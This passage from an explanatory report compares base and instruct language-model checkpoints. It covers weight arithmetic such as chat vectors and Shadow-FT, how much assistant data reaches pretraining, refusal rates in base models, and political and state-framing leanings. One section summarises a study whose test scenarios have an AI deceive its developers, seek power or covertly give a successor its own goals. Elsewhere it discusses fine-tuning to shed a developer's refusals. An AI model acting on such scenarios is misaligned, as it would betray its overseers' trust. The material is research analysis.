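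| Chat release, Chinese text, fine-tuning | 6.46 | 13.0% | 11.5% | 14.5% |
| Base checkpoint, Chinese text, chat vector | 7.03 | 13.5% | 3.0% | 8.0% |
| Base checkpoint, Chinese text, fine-tuning, chat vector | 7.37 | 7.5% | 4.0% | 2.5% |

The model that never received Llama 2's post-training was by far the least safe in these categories, even after training on 80,000 examples. Adding the vector to it cut unsafe answers about insults from 66% to 7.5%, with no further training. The vector made little difference in categories where the model was already fairly safe, such as physical harm. Huang and colleagues report that the models with the vector declined inappropriate requests in Chinese, so the vector carried refusals into the new language.

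The method also worked with Korean and Mistral-based models, which scored higher with a chat vector than comparable models made by ordinary fine-tuning. Vectors from Tülu 2 and Xwin, two chat models that other groups had made from Llama 2, also worked on the Chinese Llama model. A fine-tuner can therefore choose whose post-training to add, as long as that post-training started from the same base checkpoint.

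Adding the vector sometimes also made a model answer in the vector's original language. With the full vector, one model made from an existing Chinese version of Llama answered only 20.9% of the safety prompts in Chinese. Halving the vector raised this to 99.9%, but unsafe answers about insults rose from 2.5% to 47.5%, and the general score fell from 7.07 to 4.61. When the model had first been fine-tuned on Chinese instructions, half the vector kept its answers both safe and in Chinese. The right amount of D depends on what the fine-tuner has already taught the model. The study relied on automatic judges, and Huang and colleagues did not have the data to compare the method with running Llama 2's reinforcement learning again in Chinese.

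### Shadow-FT

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow-FT*, used the same arithmetic for ordinary fine-tuning. They had found that training an instruct release directly often brought little improvement and sometimes made it worse. They therefore trained the base checkpoint instead, subtracted its original weights to get the change d, and added d to the instruct release:

new weights = (B + D) + [(B + d) − B] = B + D + d

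This is the same sum as for a chat vector, with d in place of c. Conventional fine-tuning also gives B + D + d, but its d is learned on B + D.

Adding a change learned on one checkpoint to another makes sense only if their weights are similar. Wu and colleagues measured the gap by summing the absolute differences between the two sets of weights and dividing by the sum of the absolute values of both sets. Identical weights would give 0. The base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B gave about 0.016, although they behave very differently.

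They trained seven models on 2,000 general instruction examples and tested them on 19 benchmarks of mathematics, code and knowledge. Each score below is the mean of the full fine-tuning and LoRA results.

| Model | Untouched instruct release | Conventional fine-tuning | Shadow-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 68.0 | 65.7 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.6 | 69.2 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 74.6 | 73.4 | 75.9 |
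| Qwen2.5 32B | 74.5 | 74.8 | 75.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.2 | 28.1 | 29.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.4 | 47.5 | 48.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.8 | 56.0 | 56.2 |

Shadow-FT scored highest every time, but it beat the untouched release by at most 1.4 points. Its clearest advantage was avoiding the losses that conventional fine-tuning caused in the Qwen3 models. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained on programming data, its average code score fell from 50.9 to 41.5 with conventional LoRA but rose from 50.9 to 51.7 with Shadow-FT. Some of the larger gains are less certain. Programming data raised Qwen3 8B's mathematics average from 74.5 to 77.4, but most of the improvement came from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems.

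Wu and colleagues think the instruct release's earlier training gets in the way of new learning. When they trained Qwen3 8B, the instruct release's initial loss was 22.6% higher than the base checkpoint's, and its initial gradient, the slope that determines each training step, was 3.25 times as large. Alternatively, the new examples may have been worse than those Alibaba, the model's developer, had used. Training the instruct release to imitate them would then undo some of Alibaba's work, whereas a change learned on the base checkpoint would do so less directly. Either explanation is a reason to be cautious about fine-tuning a strong instruct release on a small, general dataset.

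In later work, *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues took the changes that fine-tuning had made to Llama 3.0 8B and added them to the base checkpoint of Llama 3.1 8B. The resulting model followed instructions better than Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. *Soro* (2026) reports that the best blend for its Tajik chatbot was about 80% of its own fine-tuned weights and 20% of the weights of Google's Gemma 3 instruct release.

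Shadow-FT needs a matching base checkpoint, so it cannot be used with a model such as Qwen3 32B, whose base weights are not public. *Logit Grafting* partly works around this kind of problem. It takes the difference between the scores that a small base checkpoint and its post-trained version give to each possible next token, and adds it to a larger model's scores as the larger model generates text, without changing that model's weights.

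### What the mixed route means for refusals and persona

Shadow-FT adds all of D back, so it would do little for someone who chose a base checkpoint to avoid the developer's refusals. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, adding D transferred much of Llama 2's safety behaviour. The mixed route suits people who want to keep the developer's assistant and teach it something new.

Shadow-FT may even preserve refusals better than conventional fine-tuning does. If the new data contain answers to requests that the instruct release would refuse, the SFT loss pushes the instruct release more strongly towards complying than it pushes the base checkpoint, because the base checkpoint refuses less. Shadow-FT transfers only the base checkpoint's weaker push to the instruct release. This is a prediction from how the loss works, and Wu and colleagues' benchmarks cannot confirm it because they cover mathematics,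 code and knowledge.

The persona is harder to predict. If the fine-tuner's data give the assistant a new name, d makes that name more likely, but D still makes the developer's name more likely too. One cannot tell from the summed weights which name the model will use, and it may change with the system message. A fine-tuner who takes this route should therefore ask the finished model who it is, with and without a system message, and measure its refusals again.

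## How raw are today's base checkpoints?

Assistant behaviour can now enter a model before post-training, because crawled web pages contain chatbots' answers and because developers deliberately add instructions and model-written text. Developers also filter out text that they do not want a model to imitate. Recent base checkpoints are therefore less raw than people usually assume when they choose one to avoid a developer's assistant training. The assumption is fair for Pythia, a family of research models whose training text, the Pile, dates from before chatbot transcripts were common.

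### Chatbot answers on the web

Since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, people have posted large numbers of its answers online, where web crawlers collect them. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately include synthetic data, meaning text that a model wrote. But DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and it thinks the base checkpoint may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly.

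It is less clear that a model learns a persona this way. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, counted occurrences of the phrase "as an AI language model" in several training datasets. The phrase never appears in the Pile. It appears 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a later collection that resembles OLMo 2's pretraining text, and 2,400 to 2,900 times per billion tokens in OLMo 2's instruction data. That is roughly 700 occurrences in all of Dolma and 1,700 in an instruction dataset about one four-thousandth of its size.

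Šekrst then followed the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 through 32 checkpoints from before post-training. At each one, the model wrote 1,250 continuations of prompts about inner life, such as "Are you conscious?" Šekrst expected the model to speak as an AI more often as it trained on more web text. This behaviour appeared early in training but then levelled off at between 6 and 45 cases per checkpoint. About three quarters of the cases came from prompts that asked for a story about a chatbot. When the prompt asked the question directly, the model spoke as an AI 0.8% of the time. It mentioned AIs in the third person in 29% of all continuations, so it had learned to write about chatbots without learning to speak as one by default.

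A larger model might learn more from the same pages, and newer crawls probably contain more chatbot text (Google's Gemma 4 uses data up to January 2025). But this small OLMo model began speaking as an AI by default only with supervised fine-tuning on the instruction data. A developer who moves such data into pretraining could therefore change a base checkpoint more than web text does.

### Instructions and model-written text

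According to the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), Alibaba's pretraining data for Qwen2 already included multi-task instruction data, which are examples of many tasks with their instructions and answers. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes how Alibaba then used Qwen2's instruct models to prepare pretraining data for Qwen2.5. These models scored candidate texts for quality and sorted them by subject, and the largest also generated new training text, particularly on mathematics, code and general knowledge.

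An instruct model could pass on its dispositions by writing training data or by scoring it. The text it writes may have its tone and omissions, and if it gives higher scores to careful, polite prose, more of that prose gets into the training data. Benchmark scores cannot show how much this affects refusals or political answers.

The amounts are clearest for Olmo 3. Of the 100 billion tokens used in mid-training, Ettinger and colleagues list 5 billion from Flan, a public collection of tasks written as instructions. Another 1.1 billion come from the data the Allen Institute assembled for the supervised fine-tuning of Tülu 3, its earlier assistant. Nearly 8 billion more are step-by-step reasoning, some of it from other developers' models, including Google's Gemini and Alibaba's QwQ. Together, these make up about 14% of the mix.

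OLMo 2's instruction data are a variant of the Tülu 3 set. If Olmo 3's portion contains the phrase "as an AI language model" at the rate Šekrst found, the phrase would appear nearly 3,000 times in mid-training, near the end of pretraining. That is about four times as often as in all of Dolma. The Allen Institute may have removed some of these examples first, so this estimate is only an indication of how much a small share of instruction data can add.

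Other developers use much longer mid-training stages. Nvidia's Nemotron-4 was trained on 9 trillion tokens, 1 trillion of them in mid-training, according to *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025). *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that recent coding models, including Qwen3-Coder-Next and GLM-5, are mid-trained on hundreds of billions of tokens of long documents and agentic data (records of a model working through a task with tools). The paper's proposed recipe uses mostly natural software-engineering data, with a limited share of these agent records. It leaves the tools' responses out of the loss, much as supervised fine-tuning leaves out the user's prompts.

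Some researchers have gone further and pretrained on almost nothing but questions and answers. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes turning each web document into about three instruction-answer pairs, which produced roughly 300 billion tokens from one web collection. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a model with 600 million weights, pretrained entirely on synthetic queries, reasoning and answers. For comparison, the team pretrained two otherwise identical models on Wikipedia and on educational PDFs. Neither could give valid answers to multiple-choice questions without post-training. Even after a short round of it, they scored 16 to 17 points lower than the synthetic-data model on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points lower on open-ended ones. Fine-tuners can't get a version of the synthetic-data model without assistant training, because its only stage of pretraining is also its assistant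 training.

### Filtering

Google has filtered the pretraining data of its Gemma models since the first release. *Gemma* (2024) reports that Google used hand-written rules and automatic classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content, partly to reduce the risk of "unwanted or unsafe utterances". *Gemma 2* (2024) reports the same techniques for the next models, and the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives the same aim in almost the same words.

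Filtering pages out of the training data gives a base checkpoint fewer examples of certain kinds of text, so it may write them rarely or badly. It does not teach the model to apologise and decline, as instruction data can. Filtering may also be harder for a fine-tuner to reverse than a trained refusal. A model that refuses to explain something may still have learned the facts, and training on examples of compliance can get the model to state them. If the facts were missing from its training data, the fine-tuner has to supply them.

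Developers differ widely in what they remove. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and sorted their methods of removing harmful content into eight strategies. A filter can also affect values unintentionally. Alibaba filtered Qwen2.5's data for quality, but a model that scores quality might also give crude or aggressive writing lower scores. A base checkpoint trained on filtered data therefore reflects some of its developer's judgements, even if that data contained no instructions.

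### Seed-OSS with and without instruction data

In August 2025, ByteDance's Seed team released two versions of a base checkpoint with 36 billion weights. The team included synthetic instruction data in the pretraining of Seed-OSS-36B-Base but not Seed-OSS-36B-Base-woSyn. ByteDance Seed's *Seed-OSS Open-Source Models Release* (2025) explains that the team wanted to give researchers both options because such data may affect research on post-training.

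The results in ByteDance Seed's *Seed-OSS Open-Source Models* (2025) show what the instruction data did for ability.

| Benchmark | With instruction data | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 81.7 | 61.3 | +20.4 |
| MBPP (programming) | 80.6 | 74.6 | +6.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder academic questions) | 65.1 | 60.4 | +4.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 76.8 | 75.6 | +1.2 |
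| AGIEval, English (exam questions) | 70.7 | 70.1 | +0.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 90.8 | 90.3 | +0.5 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 87.7 | 87.2 | +0.5 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 82.1 | 81.9 | +0.2 |
| MMLU (academic questions) | 84.9 | 84.8 | +0.1 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 5.8 | 7.4 | −1.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 31.7 | 35.2 | −3.5 |

Most of the benefit is on one benchmark, MATH. The instruction data may have contained many similar worked problems, though ByteDance does not describe them. The twin did better on the two tests at the bottom, but one of them, GPQA Diamond, has only 198 questions, so the gap there is about seven answers.

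All 11 tests measure ability, and ByteDance published no tests of refusals or political answers for either version. *Seed OSS 36B Base absolute heresy*, a community page for a modified copy, reports that the original Seed-OSS-36B-Base refused 93 of 100 unspecified prompts, but gives no figure for its twin. To find out what the instruction data contributed, someone would have to put the same prompts to both versions, then fine-tune both on the same examples and test them again. The comparison would still be imperfect because ByteDance does not say how much instruction data it used or whether the twin saw other text instead.

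Fine-tuners also need to know which of the two base versions other models were trained from. ByteDance made its instruct release from the version with instruction data, so that is the one to subtract when calculating D, the changes made by post-training. Subtracting the version without that data would include the data's effect in D. Nous Research also started from the version with instruction data for Hermes 4.3, which rarely refuses, so any dispositions that data added evidently didn't prevent this.

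### Trinity-Large-TrueBase and Trinity-Large-Base

Arcee AI published Trinity-Large-TrueBase, an early checkpoint of its largest model, as a rawer starting point. The company writes in *Trinity Large* that most "base" releases contain some instruction data and that this one does not. It recommends the checkpoint to researchers who want to see what a model learns from pretraining alone.

TrueBase comes from the same training run as Trinity-Large-Base, but the two differ in much more than instruction data. The table draws on Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-TrueBase* and *Trinity-Large-Base*, and on the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026).

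| | TrueBase | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining tokens | 10 trillion | 17 trillion |
| Data | First of three phases | All three phases, with more mathematics and code in the later ones |
| Learning rate | Still at its peak | Lowered to a twentieth of its peak |
| Longest text it can handle | 8,192 tokens | About 512,000 tokens |
| Instruction data, according to the model's page | None | None |
| MMLU | 78.5 | 82.6 |
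| MMLU-Pro | 51.6 | 66.0 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 48.2 | 65.2 |

If Base turned out to refuse more often than TrueBase, any of these differences might be responsible. Lowering the learning rate (annealing) can change a model noticeably, either by itself or together with the data used at that point. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports scores for a different model just before and after an annealing phase that made up about 1% of its training tokens. The model's MMLU score rose from 62.5 to 67.1, while six other scores moved by less than a point. To isolate the effect of instruction data in Trinity, someone would have to continue training from TrueBase twice, with the same schedule and number of tokens, and include the instruction data in only one of the runs.

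The page for Base is also hard to reconcile with the technical report. Sirovatka and colleagues write that they included Flan and other instruction-style examples in the data used to extend the model to longer texts, to preserve its ability to follow instructions. Base is a checkpoint from after that stage. Arcee AI may be using "instruction data" to mean only post-training examples, but a fine-tuner who read only the model's page would conclude that Base was trained on no instruction examples at all.

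TrueBase was trained on no instruction data in Arcee AI's sense, but it did learn from text that other models wrote. DatologyAI, which prepared the data, generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for a mix of 20 trillion. Most of these were rewritten web pages, some of them converted into questions and answers. All three phases drew on the same mix in different proportions, so TrueBase has very probably seen trillions of the synthetic tokens.

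Checkpoints from before annealing are still useful for experiments. *TheBioCollection* (2026), which presents a collection of biology texts, uses Gravity-16B-A3B partly because its developer had published such a checkpoint. According to the paper, much of the most important learning happens during annealing, and starting from that checkpoint was meant to show the effect of the collection's texts at that stage without another developer's data mixed in. For ordinary fine-tuning, Arcee AI recommends Base, because annealing typically improves the results.

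Arcee AI has not published a test of refusals on the Trinity pair, and apparently no one else has either. Arcee AI's benchmarks also do not cover political answers. It is reasonable to expect TrueBase to have fewer assistant habits than Base, but so far the only evidence for this is what went into the two models.

### Control tokens

Base checkpoints also differ in how ready they are for a chat template. The markers that open and close turns are control tokens, vocabulary entries that do not occur in ordinary text. Every token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the model, and training adjusts this list mainly when the token appears. If the pretraining data never included the markers, their embeddings contain almost no learned information.

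This matters most to people who use LoRA, which normally leaves the embeddings frozen, so the small trained matrices have to learn the chat format while the markers' embeddings stay unchanged. A fine-tuner can also train the embeddings, which takes more memory, or replace the markers with plain words such as "Question" and "Answer". If the developer has already trained the markers, the fine-tuner can use the official template with LoRA without either workaround.

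A base checkpoint with trained chat markers has probably already seen conversations, because a model can learn what a marker means only from text that contains it. Such a checkpoint may also behave more like an assistant inside the chat template than outside it. Šekrst found that the post-trained OLMo 2, when used without the template, mostly went back to describing itself the way the base checkpoint did. The absence of trained markers is weaker evidence that a checkpoint is raw, because developers can present instructions in plain text. The pretraining data for *FineInstructions*, for example, used only the words "Instruction" and "Answer" as labels.

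Two checkpoints with the same vocabulary may use its special tokens differently. Google's base and instruct versions of Gemma 4 have the same tokens, including some reserved for the instruct format. The base version ends its output with a general end-of-text token, while the instruct version uses a marker that closes the turn. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* therefore tells fine-tuners to add the right one to their training examples. Without it, the new model may not learn when to stop.

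### A checklist

A fine-tuner can learn a lot about how raw a checkpoint is from its model page and technical report:

- **Stage.** Find out whether the developer saved the checkpoint before or after mid-training and annealing.
- **Date of the text.** Web text from before November 2022 contains very few chatbot answers. Later text may contain many.
- **Instruction data.** Read the sections on mid-training and on extending the model to longer texts as well as the one on pretraining. Look for Flan, question-answer pairs, reasoning traces and agentic data, which developers may not count as instruction data.
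- **Model-written text.** Note how much there is and which model wrote it. Check whether an instruct model also selected or scored the rest.
- **Filters.** See what the developer removed and whether the aim was safety, quality or privacy.
- **Control tokens.** Check whether the developer trained the chat markers and which token ends an answer.
- **Gaps.** Treat anything the developer leaves out as unknown, and test for it. Put the same prompts to the checkpoint with and without the chat template. To compare several checkpoints, fine-tune each on the same small data set first, because the team behind *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* found that scores taken directly from base checkpoints did not reliably predict results after post-training.

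## What refusals and leanings does a base checkpoint already carry?

Base checkpoints refuse some harmful requests, and some checkpoints have a slight political leaning. Post-training usually strengthens these tendencies and sometimes adds new ones. Someone who fine-tunes a base checkpoint therefore avoids much of the developer's influence but still starts with the checkpoint's existing tendencies.

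### Refusals before post-training

Base checkpoints already refuse some harmful requests, although many researchers used to think that models learn to refuse only in post-training. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base checkpoints (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and to their chat versions. They counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". The base checkpoints refused 48% of the requests on average, and the chat models refused 90%. Post-training therefore raised the odds of refusing a harmful request about tenfold, from roughly 0.9 to 9, but left the refusal rate for harmless requests at 3%.

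LLaMA 1's training data probably contained no chatbot refusals. Meta collected the web text before ChatGPT's launch, and other sources, such as books and code, made up less than 10% of the data. LLaMA 1 still refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, whereas its chat version, Vicuna 7B, gave long moral explanations. The Qwen and Gemma base checkpoints are newer than ChatGPT, and many of their refusals read like those of their chat versions.

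One reader suspected that developers had given these "base" models some safety training before release, and suggested testing Pythia, whose training data are public. A follow-up in the comments found that Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests, and all of them when the prompt began with Vicuna's system message. That message describes a chat between a curious user and an AI assistant that gives helpful, detailed and polite answers, but does not mention refusing. Many of the new refusals were what Kissane and colleagues call "incompetent": the model claimed that it didn't understand the request or couldn't carry it out.

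Readers proposed several explanations for refusals in base checkpoints. One is that ChatGPT's answers may have leaked into the newer models' web text, which could explain why Qwen and Gemma refuse in a chatbot's style, but not why LLaMA 1 and Pythia refuse at all. Another reader pointed to the developers' choices of data. Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining text, which may have left refusals among the likelier continuations. Alibaba included instruction data in Qwen2's pretraining, and may have done the same for Qwen 1.5. This reader stopped favouring the explanation after considering LLaMA 1, but still thought such choices could account for the newer models' more fluent refusals.

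Base models might also refuse without having seen any chatbot text. In ordinary writing, assistants often decline to do harmful things, so a model predicting what an assistant would say will sometimes predict a refusal. One commenter added that a base model would probably expect a "henchman" to have fewer scruples. The jump from 13% to 100% in Pythia fits this account well, because adding a system message that described the speaker was enough to cause it. But the message also made the prompt longer and changed its format, so swapping "assistant" for "henchman" in an otherwise identical prompt would be a cleaner test.

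The exact rates depend heavily on details like these. When Gemma's base checkpoint received the official chat template, it mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense, so Kissane and colleagues added colons and changed the label on the model's turn from "model" to "assistant". If the word "assistant" encourages refusals, this edit may have raised Gemma's score. They also left out Vicuna's system message when they tested LLaMA 1, and the Pythia result suggests how much that decision could matter. Detecting refusals by their opening phrases can miss an unusually worded refusal or count a confused "I cannot understand" as one. Kissane and colleagues advise against reading too much into the exact figures. They note that Qi and colleagues had already recorded refusals from the base checkpoints of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 1 7B, so the basic finding does not rest on their three models alone.

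In the Qwen and Gemma families, refusal relied on the same internal feature before and after post-training. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) extends that comparison to the base, SFT and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Later researchers seem to have built on the 2024 refusal rates without measuring refusal on newer base checkpoints. The closest to a recent figure is the community report of a very high refusal rate for Seed-OSS-36B-Base, whose pretraining included instruction data.

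These results may help explain why Hartford's Dolphin model refused a drug request although its Mistral base checkpoint reportedly did not. If pretraining links the assistant role with refusing, fine-tuning could bring out refusals just by teaching the model to speak in that role. Hartford's filters may also have missed some refusals in the fine-tuning data, so this case alone can't show that pretraining was the cause.

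### Expectations about how AI behaves

Pretraining text contains many descriptions of AI systems, from research papers to science fiction. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these descriptions affect how a model behaves when told it is an AI assistant. The study compared four models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text and then about 50 billion tokens of mid-training data.

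One model's data contained the usual amount of text about AI. For another, the team used a blocklist to remove most of that text, replacing about 9% of the pretraining data. The other two models had unfiltered data plus model-written documents, making up about 1% of the data, in which an AI faced a high-stakes decision. In one model's documents the AI chose the misaligned action, such as deceiving its developers or seeking power, and in the other's it chose the aligned one.

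The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering one aligned and one misaligned action. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the model's own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, and the team held back the other 1,503 to see whether any effect would generalise.

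| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, situations covered | Misaligned choices, situations held back |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

A model guessing between two options would choose the misaligned action 50% of the time. The unfiltered model was close to that, and even adding documents about misaligned AI did not create a clear preference for misaligned actions. Adding documents about aligned AI had a much larger effect, which also appeared in situations they did not cover. Removing text about AI helped less than adding these documents.

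Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, using 2.15 million conversations for SFT and 270,000 preference pairs for DPO. They retested the models with a system message asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, against 9% for the model trained on extra documents about aligned AI. The model trained on documents about misaligned AI also did better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early examples of bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. A base checkpoint's score therefore doesn't reliably predict how it will compare with others after post-training.

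A fine-tuner may be able to use the same method on an existing base checkpoint. The team took one that had finished mid-training and trained it on another billion tokens, half of them from the documents about aligned AI. After post-training, it chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model that had seen such documents throughout pretraining. The models with the added documents scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average across seven ability benchmarks.

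These models answered only two-choice questions, so the results don't show what they would do with tools. The safety examples in the post-training data were mostly about misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, and had little to do with deception or power-seeking. Examples aimed at those behaviours might have closed more of the gap. Tice and colleagues also did not use reinforcement learning and could not afford to repeat the pretraining runs with different random seeds.

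### Political leanings

Several comparisons have found that base checkpoints lean less to the left than their instruct releases. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gave three pairs of base and instruct models policy questions from a large US voter survey. They placed the answers on a scale fitted to real voters' answers, where −5 is strongly Democratic and +5 is strongly Republican. On the 2022 questions, the instruct releases clustered around −2.75, close to the average of −3.06 for voters who called themselves strong Democrats. The base checkpoints of Qwen 2.5 7B and Falcon 3 were near the centre, but the Llama 3.1 70B base checkpoint was already at −1.73.

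| Model | Leftward shift after post-training, 2022 questions | Leftward shift after post-training, 2024 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 | 1.6 |

Post-training also made the answers more consistent. The base checkpoints gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers, while the instruct releases were about as consistent as strongly partisan voters. A fine-tuner who starts from one of these releases inherits a fairly coherent political profile along with the assistant behavior.

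Tests that ask for longer answers show a similar difference. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) asked models about Joe Biden and Donald Trump and compared the sentiment of the answers. The base checkpoints of Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8×7B and Qwen 1.5 72B already favoured Biden, but by less than their instruct releases. On neutral questions, the average gap in sentiment was 0.127 for the base checkpoints and 0.184 for the instruct releases. On questions about the negative aspects of the candidates' policies, the gap was 0.012 for base and 0.117 for instruct. *Quantifying Generative Media Bias* (2024) compared real news articles with model-written ones and found a significant political shift only in the instruction-tuned models. The paper suggests that these models may have adopted the style of their instruction data.

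### Why questionnaires suit base checkpoints badly

A base checkpoint only continues text, so it may not answer a questionnaire. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) put yes-or-no questions directly to Llama and OLMo base checkpoints, but could not calculate a score because the models gave neither answer. Other base checkpoints answer in the right format but ignore the question. Aldahoul and colleagues dropped Mistral Nemo from their comparison because its base checkpoint always chose whichever option came first. The three models they kept mostly gave the same answers when the options changed places.

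A score near zero is also ambiguous. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, used 89 political statements in three versions: the original, a rewording and a politically reversed form. They combined these with ten ways of asking for a response and ran each prompt three times on 11 models. Their measure of bias is

½[(A_R − D_R) − (A_L − D_L)]

where A_R and D_R are the shares of right-wing statements that the model agreed and disagreed with, and A_L and D_L are the same for left-wing statements. It runs from −1 for a fully left-wing model to +1 for a fully right-wing one. Base checkpoints scored near zero, and the instruction-tuned models were generally further left. But a model that agrees with every statement also scores zero, because A_R and A_L are then both 1 and cancel out. So, on average, does a model that answers at random. The measure cannot tell a politically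 balanced checkpoint from a confused one.

The choice of test statements can also skew the results. Many earlier studies used the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz that includes a statement about whether astrology is accurate. Faulborn and colleagues compared it with questions from the World Values Survey, an established academic survey, and found that the quiz exaggerated the bias of some models, including GPT-3.5.

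*Leveraging In-Context Learning* put example questions and answers in the prompt and found that instruction tuning had only a small or moderate effect on bias for most questions. Tuning reversed the direction of the bias on a few, including one about stay-at-home parenting for both Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Part of the gap between base and instruction-tuned checkpoints in other studies may therefore come from base checkpoints failing to answer properly. However, the model may copy the examples' politics as well as their format.

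### Do the leanings begin in pretraining?

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, compared models' answers with their training data. They used 239 statements from European websites that match voters with parties, and collected 2,160 answers to each statement from each model. On eight policy issues, including migration and social welfare, the Olmo 3 7B base checkpoint leaned in the same direction as its post-trained versions, but less strongly. On two of those issues, its lean was not statistically significant.

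An automatic classifier then sorted samples of the training documents by political leaning. The main pretraining data had 1.77 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, and the SFT data had 6.28, although a smaller share of the SFT data was political. Across the eight issues, the base checkpoint's positions correlated at 0.92 with those in its pretraining data, and the SFT model's positions correlated at 0.96 with those in the SFT data.

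These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each rests on only eight points and the political positions in the four pretraining and mid-training datasets had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another. Olmo's base checkpoint would therefore match almost any of these datasets, including text it never trained on. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show cause and effect, and Olmo 3 was the only model for which they could follow every stage.

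The findings are still compatible with those of Aldahoul and colleagues, who write that post-training "introduced or substantially amplified" the leaning. Pretraining could give a model a weak lean that post-training then makes stronger and more consistent. For a fine-tuner who wants to avoid a left-leaning assistant, a base checkpoint is probably a better starting point than its instruct release, but training it on similarly one-sided instruction data could bring the lean back.

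### State framing in Chinese base checkpoints

In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) tested whether Chinese models' pro-government answers come from Chinese web text, as critics of these models often assume. They gave models invented disputes between two countries, such as one in which a country shoots down another's aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably. They also swapped the countries' roles and order. Their main results use only the 31 scenarios in which most models' preferences were consistent between the two questions.

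The table gives the results for English prompts as log-odds of favouring China. Zero is neutral, and +2.91 means odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour.

| Model and developer | Base checkpoint | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Baichuan 2 7B (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| Yi 1.5 9B (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 |
| GLM 4 9B (Zhipu AI) | −1.47 | −0.10 |

Qwen changed by far the most during post-training. Its base checkpoint was statistically indistinguishable from neutral in English and moved only 0.13 towards China when the prompts were in Chinese. The chat version favoured China most strongly against Japan and the United States, and much less against Indonesia. The three Western models in the study, from Meta, Google and Mistral AI, moved against China during post-training, so a national tilt is not unique to Chinese developers.

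State framing does not easily explain the results for the other Chinese models. Yi moved slightly against China, and Baichuan's chat version was not clearly different from neutral. GLM's base checkpoint had unusually strong preferences between countries, which post-training reduced. Bladon and Bent suspect that this checkpoint had already been trained on instruction data, so it may not be a clean example of a model before post-training.

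Qwen's base checkpoint put more than 99% of its probability on the two permitted answers, which makes the contrast with its chat version more convincing. Mistral's base checkpoint put less than 0.1% on them. Bladon and Bent still accept that base checkpoints may have leanings that this kind of question does not reveal.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) used a different method and also found a gap between the base and instruct versions of Qwen 2.5. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, they trained the base checkpoint to reproduce the instruct release's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then looked for other prompts on which the two still differed. Out of 518 groups of prompts, one about politically sensitive Chinese topics showed the largest difference. The same group did not stand out when they repeated the procedure with Llama 2. This pattern would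 be expected if post-training had changed how Qwen handles these topics, but it does not show what the base checkpoint would have answered or that Alibaba intended the change.

In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed by experiment that pretraining text can also create pro-government answers. They continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, which had seen little Chinese text, on news articles scripted by the Chinese government. They also trained versions on other state-controlled news about the same subjects and on ordinary Chinese web text. They then gave each version standard post-training in English.

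After training on only 6,400 scripted news articles, the model answered Chinese prompts about China's government more favourably than the original did in nearly 80% of comparisons, where about 50% would mean no effect. The other two kinds of Chinese text had a smaller effect in the same direction. When Waight and colleagues asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the version trained on scripted news answered no and cited the "people's democracy". English post-training had not removed the effect, although Chinese post-training might have removed more of it.

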